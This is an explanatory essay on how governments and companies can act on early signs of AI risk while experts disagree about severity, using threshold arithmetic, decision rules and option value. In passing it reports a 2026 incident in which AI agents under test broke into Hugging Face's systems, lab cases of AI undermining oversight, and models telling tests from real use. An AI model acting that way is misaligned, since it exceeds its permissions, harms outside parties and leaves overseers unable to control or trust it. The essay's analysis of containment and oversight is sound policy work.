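# Acting on early signs of AI risk while experts disagree about how severe it is

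## The argument and the disagreement it answers

People who study artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe and how bad that catastrophe would be. The outcomes they consider range from large cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI systems and human extinction. One argument is that some protective measures are worth taking on almost any estimate of the danger, so companies and governments can take them now without settling the disagreement.

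Estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction differ widely. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, dismisses the fear. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad.

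More discussion may not resolve the disagreement. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of debates between opposed experts, traces the dispute over extinction to differences about forecasts and causes, though both sides want much the same outcome. The disagreement with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, came down to whether AI will gain abilities gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace. Experts can settle that only by seeing how the technology develops. Even Hubinger, in a post that TheWrap quoted, called the risk from present models low, and the worry is about what later models will do.

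### Four separate questions

People often combine four questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether something is going wrong, how bad it could get, what causes it, and who is at fault. Operators can use logs to confirm that an AI system did something they had forbidden. Judging how bad such behaviour could get requires a forecast, partly about systems that nobody has built yet. Finding the cause takes an engineering investigation, and fault depends on who owed what to whom, which courts can take years to decide.

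*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, separates evidence of a problem from predictions about its severity. The panel, 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, was writing about an incident that summer in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) under test at OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel was definite that something had gone wrong but would not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two possible explanations for the incident. The simpler one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The more serious one is that current training methods can lead agents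 to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. A security lapse would be the fault of whoever ran the test, while a flaw in common training methods would implicate much of the industry. Nobody needs to settle the cause, the fault or the probability of a severe loss of control before cutting off an agent that has broken into someone else's servers.

In a containment-first approach to AI, people limit a harmful process before they have settled its full cause, its severity or who is at fault. A household with a leak does the same when it turns off the water before working out which pipe cracked or who should pay for the ceiling.

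### Early signs, mitigation and containment

An early sign is an observed event or test result that points to a possible larger danger without showing how large it is. One example is an AI agent reaching the open internet during a test meant to keep it offline.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A risk estimate is a person's judgement of both. It helps to separate the two because people who sound equally worried may be worried about different things. One person may see a one in a thousand chance of extinction, while another may see a one in three chance of an attack that shuts hospitals for a week.

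Mitigation is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. For example, it is mitigation when a company tells its competitors how an agent escaped a test environment and they fix the same vulnerability. Containment is mitigation that limits what an AI system can reach or affect, such as cutting its internet access.

Only some of the measures at issue are containment, as two bills in the US House of Representatives show. According to TheWrap, the AI Kill Switch Act would require every AI developer to build in a way to shut down or suspend its models, which is containment. The FRONTIER Act, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would create a national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of potential catastrophic-risk incidents. An outside audit doesn't stop a running system, but it can lower the risk by making it more likely that someone notices a fault in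 time to fix it.

Audits and reports also produce evidence about how severe the risk is, which is what experts disagree about. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a position paper about the role of a leading machine-learning conference, gives better measurement as an example of what experts can support together even when they rank near-term and longer-term risks differently. Reporting therefore appeals to people who doubt the danger and want evidence that they are right.

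### The argument, premise by premise

An official version of the problem comes from Singapore. SCAI's *Question 9* asks how to mitigate the catastrophic risks and ongoing harms of AI when opinions differ on their severity, probability, time sensitivity and recoverability. The argument is one answer to that question. With its assumptions written out, it goes like this:

1. A sign has appeared that all sides accept as real.
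2. A measure exists whose cost is small beside the harm, even on the low estimates.
3. The measure helps, or at least does no harm, on every estimate that people hold.
4. Delay is costly.

Therefore, take the measure now and go on debating.

Premise 1 bases the argument on something observed. Without it, the same reasoning would justify precautions against any imaginable danger. Premises 2 and 3 together identify a measure that people with different risk estimates each have reason to support. Premise 4 gives the reason to act now, since if waiting had no downside, it would be sensible to wait and learn more.

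SecureWorld, which writes for security professionals, recently made the argument in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026). The researcher, Jacob Coxon, had left Anthropic in September with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. SecureWorld set that forecast aside and focused on a narrower problem that security professionals "don't need to resolve the superintelligence debate to act on". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) It argued that the companies building AI agents could not say in public how they would contain a system that stopped behaving as intended. As evidence, it cited a finding by Guidelight AI Standards, a group concerned with safety practices, that few of the top labs had published plans for shutting down a model that resists human control.

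SecureWorld made the modest recommendation that customers ask an AI vendor whether it has a published response plan for agents that exceed their permissions, and who investigates when one escapes. Asking takes almost no effort, whatever the customer thinks about extinction. TheWrap ran a looser version of the argument the same week. Its columnist thought the debate over whether AI "will kill us all" was less relevant than why nobody had yet done anything, and called for oversight of the companies that build the models. That oversight could be cheap or very expensive depending on its form, which the column doesn't specify.

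A similar argument, easily confused with this one, starts from the stakes. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a philosopher's post on an effective altruism forum, also uses numbered premises. The philosopher asks readers to grant at least a 1% chance that superintelligence arrives within five years, adds that nobody can be confident humanity would long survive it, and concludes that AI risk warrants urgent investigation and precautionary measures. In a footnote, the philosopher leaves the form of those measures for later discussion. The first commenter rejected the 1% figure and said the conclusion would fail even if it were granted, because nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that does not exist.

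That second objection seriously weakens a general case for precaution, but it does much less to weaken a proposal to cut the internet access of an agent that is running today. The argument from early signs does not depend on experts agreeing on a probability, even one as low as 1%, but its proponents have to name the measure they want and justify its drawbacks.

### What each premise depends on

Premise 1 requires the sides to accept only that the event happened, and they can still disagree about what it portends. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues described researchers seeing AI systems undermine oversight in rudimentary ways in specific laboratory settings. By September, the UN panel, which Yoshua Bengio also co-chairs, had a case from the working systems of two companies. The AI incidents of 2026 are therefore the main test of this premise. A sceptic can read them as sloppy security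 and a pessimist as an early sign of something worse, but both can accept that they occurred.

Premise 2 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because "small beside the harm" has to mean the harm after discounting for its probability and for how much of it the measure would prevent. Otherwise any token measure would pass when compared with extinction. Calculations of threshold probabilities (how likely a harm must be before a measure is worth taking) bear on this premise, as do surveys of experts, which show how low some estimates are.

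People also disagree about how large the downsides of regulation are. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of under-regulation. Someone who holds that view will think almost any measure has small downsides. For both sides to support a measure, its downsides must also look small to people who expect AI to do a great deal of good and little damage, and they will count every delayed product as a loss. Bengio and colleagues give a fair example of such a loss when they note that restricting AI in critical settings may also forgo its benefits there.

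One objection to premise 3 is that a protective measure may itself do harm. The Washington Examiner's July op-ed *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes this objection to containment in its headline. The record of early action in other fields is relevant to this premise, including the cases where the measure turned out worse than the danger.

People who disagree about how severe AI risk is can still agree on some measures. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint statement by one group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade and another who expect slow change, as with electricity. It describes many actions as "sensible in any possible future world" and lists transparency, auditing and reporting among the things both groups support. Since nobody can run both futures and compare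 them, this kind of agreement is useful evidence, but it shows only that each side sees a reason for a measure, not that the measure works.

Premise 4 concerns delay, which has two drawbacks. The UN scientific panel believes that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Winter and Bullock add in *Radical Optionality* that the institutions needed to govern very powerful AI will take years to build. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early is also risky, because it can entrench measures that do not work. The premise therefore depends partly on how much people stand to learn by waiting and how easily they can drop a measure later.

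Premise 4 also has a weak point that its proponents tend to pass over. Winter and Bullock address readers who already believe that AI powerful enough to transform society is possible, and say that defending this belief is beyond their paper's scope. A reader who thinks such AI is fifty years off has less reason to hurry, so the urgency of acting still depends on the disputed forecast. The premise is safest where waiting for forecasts to be settled is already harmful, as it is for companies whose servers an agent might break into next month.

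### Where the estimates start to matter again

Some opponents of AI regulation object to acting at all under this kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) responded to the computer scientists behind the blog *AI Snake Oil*, who held that the state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that a reasonable person could reject. Tokson replied that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify, such as pandemics and climate change. For possible catastrophes, he recommended a "maximin" rule, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

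The argument from early signs can rest on measures that even a sceptic would consider worthwhile. Justifying such measures does not require the controversial belief, so the *AI Snake Oil* principle gives no ground for blocking them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write that blog, are the "slow change" side of the joint statement in Asterisk, where they support mandatory transparency about safety measures.

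Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes probably outweigh the harms. This is the best general reply to the argument, because estimates of the risk's severity matter once a measure would give up large benefits. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced models until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told TheWrap that this would be a "profound mistake" because the United States would give up innovation and competitiveness, China would carry on, and the underlying risks would remain.

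Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate and expects the ban to work could think it well worth those losses, while someone who shares Franzen's would see a large sacrifice for very little benefit. Rewording the premises won't make the ban a measure both sides support. Its supporters have to win the argument about severity, or at least about probability, before they can expect the other side to accept the losses.

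The least burdensome measures are the easiest to pass, but they may do little against the outcomes that worry people most. Someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10% will not feel much safer because of a rule on incident reports. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended starting from humility, since nobody knows whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across nearly all tasks) is possible, and weighing which prudent steps to take now. Such steps can still fall far short of what the danger would require if the pessimists are right.

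## When one measure passes under several risk estimates

For a single decision, simple arithmetic shows when a measure's cost is small beside the harm. Suppose a catastrophe would do damage L, in dollars, and has probability p if nobody takes the measure. The expected loss (the damage weighted by its probability) is p × L. If the measure removes a fraction r of the probability, the expected loss falls to (1 − r) × p × L, so the measure is worth the difference, p × r × L. A measure that costs c is therefore worth taking when

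p × r × L > c

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold probability, above which the measure is worth its cost:

threshold = c / (r × L)

To use this, people only need to know whether p is above or below the threshold, so a disagreement about p matters only when some estimates are above it and others are below.

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%, a gap similar to those found in surveys of experts. Both accept that the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and that a measure would cut its probability by a tenth. (The loss, the reduction and the costs that follow are invented for illustration.) The measure is then worth $1 billion to the sceptic and $250 billion to the worried expert.

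If the measure costs $0.5 billion, the threshold is 0.05%. Both estimates are above that, so both people should want the measure, even though one thinks the catastrophe is 250 times as likely as the other does. At $50 billion the threshold is 5%, and only the person with the higher estimate should want it. At $500 billion the threshold is 50%, and even the person who puts the risk at 25% should turn the measure down. Their disagreement about p affects the decision only if the measure costs between $1 billion and $250 billion.

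The most sceptical person in the group determines the most that everyone will agree to spend. If a third person joins who puts the probability at 0.001%, that limit drops from $1 billion to $10 million. Someone who gives the danger no chance at all will support only measures whose other benefits cover their cost. Better computer security might be one, since it also keeps out ordinary thieves. These side benefits are subtracted from c, so the threshold is zero when they cover the whole cost.

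The sceptic would pay more for a more effective measure, even with the same estimate of the risk. If the measure removed half the probability instead of a tenth, the sceptic would pay up to $5 billion for it.

The formula compares a measure with doing nothing, so a measure can pass and still be a worse use of the money than something else. It also needs a clear baseline for p. A commenter on an essay about extinction forecasts gave the example of an asteroid that people would almost certainly deflect. The chance that it hits is close to zero only because someone would act, so the low probability is not a reason to leave the asteroid alone. The baseline is harder to define for AI, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway. Two people who quote different probabilities may be assuming different amounts of safety work.

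### Disagreement about the damage and the remedy

People who disagree about p often disagree about L too, and the differences multiply. If the sceptic expects only $1 trillion in damage, the measure is worth $100 million to them, so the $0.5 billion version no longer passes.

Differences in estimated probability and severity can also cancel out. One person might see a 25% chance of a cyberattack that costs $40 billion, while another sees a 0.1% chance of a collapse that costs $10 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion in both cases. If tighter limits on what AI agents can reach would cut either expected loss by a tenth, both people would pay up to $1 billion for those limits.

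Disagreement about r can lead the worried expert to oppose a measure that the sceptic supports. Suppose the measure is a rule on reporting incidents. The worried expert fears a system capable enough to hide what it is doing, so they might think the rule removes just 0.01% of the risk, which makes it worth $250 million to them. The sceptic thinks it removes 10%, which still makes it worth $1 billion to them. If the rule costs $500 million, the sceptic will favour it and the worried expert will not.

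A low cost won't bring about agreement if one side thinks the measure would raise the risk, for example by driving development somewhere less careful. For that side r is below zero, and so is p × r × L. If the sceptic thinks the measure would make the catastrophe 1% more likely than it already is, they expect it to do $100 million of damage even if it is free. A smaller p reduces the expected damage but never turns it into a benefit. The sceptic could still be persuaded by side benefits worth more than $100 million.

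Some critics of AI regulation hold this view. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not restrict AI development because restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. They recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", which have a threshold of zero in the formula. Another commenter asked whether uncertainty also weakens their argument, since people who can't estimate the risk can hardly be confident that restrictions would raise it. That criticism is fair, but it does little to justify restrictions, because someone who has no idea whether r is positive or negative has no reason to support the measure either.

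### Choosing without one agreed probability

So far each person has used their own p. A government has to make one decision, and it may not have a probability it can defend to everyone. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation.

Dominance is the least controversial decision rule. One option dominates another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens, and better in at least one case. Choosing a dominant option doesn't require probabilities, but no option in the example is dominant. If no catastrophe was coming, whoever bought the measure wasted the money, whether it cost $0.5 billion or $500 billion. A measure could dominate doing nothing only if it paid for itself even when there was no catastrophe to prevent.

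A weaker version of dominance compares expected results instead of actual ones. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, start with the set of probabilities the evidence leaves open. Under their unanimity rule, which they take from the economist Truman Bewley, one option ranks above another only if its expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high on every probability in the set. If the set runs from 0.1% to 25%, the $0.5 billion measure passes. Checking the two ends is enough because the measure's value rises in a straight line with p. Doing nothing beats the $500 billion measure on every probability. The rule therefore approves exactly the shared measures, but it cannot rank the $50 billion measure against doing nothing, so that choice remains open to dispute.

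A government sometimes has to choose even when the estimates disagree about which option is better. Gilboa and colleagues distinguish two kinds of choice: those a person can convince others are right, and those others can't convince the person are wrong. They model the first kind with unanimity and the second with the maxmin rule, which Gilboa and Schmeidler formalized in 1989. The maxmin rule finds each option's lowest expected utility across the set of estimates, then picks the option for which that value is highest.

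In the example, 25% is the worst case for every option. Doing nothing then has an expected loss of $2.5 trillion. The $50 billion measure reduces the expected loss to $2.25 trillion, for a total of $2.3 trillion including its price, so it is worth buying under maxmin. With the $500 billion measure, the total is $2.75 trillion, so doing nothing is better under maxmin.

In effect, the person with the highest risk estimate makes the decision. If someone at 60% joins, the $500 billion measure passes too. Gilboa and colleagues accept that many people find it unreasonable to judge an option by its worst-case expected utility, and they mention versions that apply maxmin to a smaller set of probabilities. If that set stopped at 3%, maxmin would spend no more than $30 billion, but someone would have to decide whose estimate to leave out.

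Maxmin also gives no weight to a sceptic who thinks the measure would backfire, whereas a unanimity rule lets that sceptic veto it. Under maxmin, raising a 0.1% risk by a hundredth doesn't affect the result because the risk is still far below 25%.

Tokson's maximin rule has nearly the same name but ignores probabilities and compares only worst outcomes. The measure in the example cuts the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, so its worst outcome is still the catastrophe, plus the cost of the measure. Taken literally, maximin would rule it out at any price. If the measure instead cut the damage by a tenth, maximin would justify spending up to $1 trillion on it, however unlikely the catastrophe. It is hard to see why a government should treat the two versions so differently.

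Robust decision making, developed by researchers at the RAND Corporation, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backward. Analysts run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for what separates the futures where it works from those where it fails. Then they ask what someone would have to believe to choose option B over option A. To reject the $50 billion measure, someone would have to believe that p × r × L is less than $50 billion, either because p is below 5% or because the measure's effect or the damage is smaller than supposed.

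Lempert and colleagues report using the method with a water agency in Southern California, whose 2005 plan had ignored climate change. They tested the plan in 200 cases, and in about 120 of them its total cost was at least 20% above the original estimate. Costs were this high only when three things happened together: rainfall fell, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more severely than expected. Keeping the same early steps but checking supply and demand every five years, and correcting course if the gap grew too large, cut the number of bad cases to about 30. The agency then added more early steps, which cut the number to 25. According to RAND, the plan won support even from people who doubted climate change, which is the kind of agreement that people making the argument about AI hope for. But these supporters could examine the water plan's details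 and prices, and most proposals about AI are much vaguer.

RAND's other example shows how one unnoticed assumption can decide the answer. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that without it Congress would pay nothing to uninsured owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were how likely a very large attack was and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee saved money at almost any level of payment above zero, and Congress renewed it. In a dispute over AI, r could easily be the unexamined assumption.

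Robust decision making does not by itself determine which option to choose. The usual advice is to choose one that does reasonably well across a wide range of plausible futures. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) examine this advice in *Tough enough?*, and one of their worries is that a measure of robustness looks a lot like a probability. When an analyst counts that a plan fails in 120 of 200 cases, each case gets the same weight, and a different sample of cases could give a different count. Mogensen and Thorstad think defenders may be able to answer this worry, but choosing the cases can still bring back the disagreement about p.

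RAND's analysts often score plans by regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best option available in the same future. In the example, buying the $50 billion measure wastes $49 billion if the sceptic is right, while refusing it forgoes $200 billion if the worried expert is right. A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small would buy the measure at any price up to about $125 billion. Unlike maxmin, this method takes into account the money wasted if the sceptic is right.

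| Rule | $0.5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Unanimity | Take it | No verdict | Refuse it |
| Maxmin | Take it | Take it | Refuse it |
| Smallest worst regret | Take it | Take it | Refuse it |
| Robust decision making | Refuse only if p is below 0.05% | Refuse only if p is below 5% | Refuse only if p is below 50% |

Every rule except strict dominance favours the $0.5 billion measure. At $50 billion, the choice of rule matters, and anyone who proposes maxmin is already taking the worried expert's side.

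### How low the bar should be

The threshold formula divides by L, so a larger loss means a lower threshold. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion instead of $10 trillion, the threshold for the $50 billion measure falls from 5% to 0.5%. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) states the general principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price wanted a slogan as memorable as "correlation is not causation" because even well-qualified people forget the principle. The paper's main example is a *Nature* editorial that told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today.

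Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals had warned that it was too cold to launch. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. Price says the standard should be far stricter for AI because eight billion lives are at stake, compared with seven on the shuttle. Price suggests using the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very rough upper limit on acceptable risk.

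That comparison is loose, because airlines run about 100,000 flights a day and nobody knows what the AI equivalent of one flight would be. Price's principle is also about when to take a risk seriously, not what to do about it. It covers p and L but not c or r. Someone who accepts it completely should want the danger investigated, but could still think a particular law costs too much or wouldn't work.

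Price argues that the burden of proof falls on people who want to set the danger aside, because wrongly dismissing it would do so much harm. An emergency room works this way when it accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on whoever wants the state to restrict people's freedom. That is closer to a criminal court, which Price also discusses, where the prosecution must prove guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Both positions can be right about different measures, since running more safety tests on a model is like the emergency room, while banning a line of research is more like the court.

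In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) reports an argument for mathematicians working on AI safety, based on lives rather than dollars. If they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, a thousandth of the world's population. Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, a top mathematics prize, in the summer of 2026 and announced straight afterwards that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. In September he set up an institute where mathematicians can work on the problem. He admits that an international treaty to slow AI down would probably do far more, but thinks the problem needs everyone who can help. Gowers joined the institute's advisory panel, although he does not share Tsimerman's level of concern and is unsure how worried to be.

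The figure of eight million is calculated without p, but it doesn't quite hold for every value of p, because it takes 0.1% to mean a tenth of a percentage point off the probability itself. To achieve that, mathematicians would have to remove 1/250 of the risk if it starts at 25%, as the worried expert believes, and all of it if it starts at 0.1%, as the sceptic believes. If 0.1% instead means a thousandth of whatever risk there is, the expected saving is about two million lives for the worried expert and 8,000 for the sceptic. Saving even 8,000 lives would be a very good use of a few dozen mathematicians' careers, so the sceptic might well support the institute. But they would have to be convinced that the work would reduce the risk by even a thousandth, and nobody has measured its effect.

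### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If a large enough loss can lower the threshold to any level, someone could use the same arithmetic to demand almost any sacrifice based on a guess. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves less than a hundredth of an expected life if only people alive today count. If 10,000 trillion future people (another invented number) count as well, it saves 10,000 expected lives.

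Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal happiness outweighs everything else. They think a similar idea strongly influences people who work on AI safety. In their view, the problem arises even without counting future people, because with billions of lives at stake, a 1% risk would seem to justify stopping AI development altogether. They see no sound method behind the 1%. Extinction by AI resembles nothing in the historical record, and there is no theory for deriving its probability, so the estimate rests only on the forecaster's feeling.

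Track records don't help much in judging forecasts of very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would need to make about 100 million forecasts before the first had a 95% chance of scoring better under a common scoring rule. So nobody could use past performance to show that a person who said 1% should have said 0.01%.

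Ignoring probabilities below some cut-off is a natural response but hard to do consistently, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 99.9%. That looks like a good trade, and so does each later one, which again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person holds a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

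Each trade looked sensible, but the whole series looks mad. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must be reckless, be timid, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A reckless theory accepts the last ticket in place of the first. A timid theory at some point refuses a tiny extra risk no matter how large the gain. The same problem arises with losses, where recklessness is close to what Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, calls fanaticism, the view that people should make large sacrifices to lower ever smaller chances of ever greater disasters.

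Each way of avoiding recklessness has a drawback. If we ignore outcomes below some probability, the result depends on how finely we divide up the outcomes. Ten more happy years might count as one outcome with a probability of one half, or as countless slightly different decades, each improbable enough to ignore. Another way is to put an upper limit on value, so that beyond some point more happy years or more lives add almost nothing. But then how much it matters to help people here could depend on how well things once went in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on badness even harder to believe, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there have already been many. That makes timidity about losses, which the AI case would need, especially hard to defend.

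Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, answer the problem without giving up ordinary decision theory. They consider a mugger with no weapon who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. An old objection to Pascal's wager is that there are many possible gods, and some might punish people for believing in another. Similarly, there are many possible muggers, and keeping the wallet might bring a reward as vast and as unlikely as the one on offer. For AI, this means that without any evidence about what a measure would do, it seems as likely to cause an extinction as to prevent one, and the two possibilities roughly cancel. Evidence about the measure's effect upsets that balance. Engineers know a fair amount about the effects of cutting off a running agent's internet access, but very little about how a vague gesture today would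 affect the survival of people in a thousand years.

A defender of shared measures can mostly avoid the paradox by keeping the loss finite and requiring a measure to pass on the lowest estimate in the group. In the worked example, a person who puts the probability at one in a billion values the measure at $1,000, so the arithmetic doesn't justify unlimited spending. A risk of 0.1% is also well within the range that ordinary safety rules cover, since it is ten thousand times the accident rate that Price took from aviation.

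This doesn't answer the complaint that the sceptic's 0.1% is itself a guess. The $0.5 billion measure has a threshold of 0.05%, so it passes at 0.1% but would fail if the true figure were less than half that. A $5 million measure that worked as well would still pass if the guess were a hundred times too high.

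## Acting now, waiting for evidence, and measures that do harm

The threshold formula assumes that a government either adopts a measure now or never does. A government can also wait a year, learn something and then decide, or adopt a measure now and drop it later. Both options change which measures are worth taking today.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Economists first worked this out for forests and wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that nobody could restore after development and whose value in its natural state was still unknown. They showed that the chance to learn more gives preservation an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out. This is option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*,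 reached a similar result using a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain value with its average will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that someone might clear for farming. In a version with invented numbers, farming yields 60 this decade and 60 the next. The standing forest yields 20 this decade and then either 150 or 10, with equal chances, depending on whether its plants turn out to be medically useful. Someone who had to decide for good today would clear it, because farming is worth 120 in total and preservation averages 100. Someone who can wait collects the 20, then keeps the forest if it is worth 150 and farms it if it is worth 10. That plan averages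 125, which is 5 more than clearing the forest today, and this difference is the option value of waiting.

All of that gain comes from responding to new information, and the OECD notes that people gain nothing by waiting if they would learn nothing. Estimates of how much option value matters in practice are few and inconsistent. A study of forests in Costa Rica found it much less important than estimating the ordinary values accurately. In a survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the 158 respondents wanted a discount for committing now instead of learning for another year. That discount was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water.

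Option value can favor acting early on AI risk, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, but it can also favor waiting, because nobody can undo some of the costs of prevention. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) weighs these two effects against each other. In its example, a pollution policy costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion of damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. In ten years, people will know whether each ton of accumulated pollution does $10 or $30 of harm a year. If the government can't recover any of the $2 billion, waiting for that information is worth $87 million more than acting now.

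The result reverses if the damage lasts longer. If only 1% of the pollution disappears each year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million. Acting now is also better, by $98 million, if the rate stays at 2% but the government could recover 90% of its money by repealing the policy. According to Sims in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, sunk costs and political inflexibility in environmental policy often favour waiting more strongly than permanent damage favours acting.

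Acting on AI risk and waiting for evidence can both have permanent effects. As Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) after its release. A company that holds the parameters back for six months can still publish them later. But a start-up that closes because of a rule probably won't reopen after the rule is repealed, and the later approval of a delayed medical AI system can't help people who died waiting for it.

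### An example over ten periods

Suppose a danger is severe with probability p. If it is severe, each period without protection carries a 20% chance of a loss of 100. A measure costs 1 per period and prevents the loss. At the end of the first of ten periods, everyone learns whether the danger is severe.

If people can drop the measure, their first choice affects only period one. From period two on they will use the measure if the danger is severe and go without it otherwise, whatever they did before. Acting in period one costs 1 and prevents an expected loss of 20p, so they should act when

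1 < 20p, which means p is above 5%.

Now suppose that adopting the measure commits them to all ten periods. Acting costs 10. Waiting exposes them to the expected loss of 20p in period one, and with probability p they then pay for the remaining nine periods. They should act at once when

10 < 20p + 9p, which means p is above about 34%.

Someone who puts p at 25% should therefore adopt the droppable measure immediately and wait a period before deciding on the binding one. Waiting has an expected cost of 7.25, compared with 10 for committing now and 50 for never acting. If the only alternative were never to act, the binding measure's threshold would also be 5%. It rises to 34% solely because waiting offers a chance to learn before committing.

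Reversibility can therefore matter more than the size of the estimates. Two people who put p at 6% and 30% should both take the measure that can be dropped later and wait on the binding one. If the binding measure had an exit clause, both should take it too.

The speed of learning matters too, but only for the binding measure:

| When the truth comes out | Threshold if people can drop the measure | Threshold if it binds for all ten periods |
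|---|---|---|
| After one period | 5% | 34% |
| After three periods | 5% | 15% |
| After five periods | 5% | 10% |
| Not within the ten periods | 5% | 5% |

Most real measures fall between easy to drop and binding. If dropping a measure costs 2, because firms have to rebuild what they took apart, the threshold is about 14%.

An exit clause doesn't make every measure worth adopting. A sceptic who puts p at 0.1% would accept a burden of at most 0.02 per period, even for the droppable version. A large enough loss can also matter more than reversibility. If the loss is 10,000 instead of 100, the thresholds fall to 0.05% and about 0.5%, and anyone even slightly worried would adopt the binding measure now.

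### The evidence dilemma

Unlike in the example, policymakers dealing with AI can't count on learning the truth on schedule and without effort or expense. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to help them with the evidence dilemma, in which acting early and waiting for proof are both risky. It arises because AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess.

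The dilemma is worse for risks from AI's future abilities. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in cybersecurity, but for future abilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They make no policy recommendations, and try to ease the dilemma by setting out what researchers know and don't know.

They also give reasons to doubt that waiting will teach people as much as hoped. A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, a problem they call the evaluation gap. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. According to the table, if learning is slow, it is better to act sooner, even on a binding measure. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives a related reason in its *Preliminary Report*, where it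 warns that current safeguards can't keep up with the growth of AI's capabilities.

Slow learning is also a problem for measures that can be dropped, though the table doesn't show it. Officials who can't tell whether a danger is mild will find it hard to justify ending a precaution against it, so a measure that looked temporary may stay in place for all ten periods.

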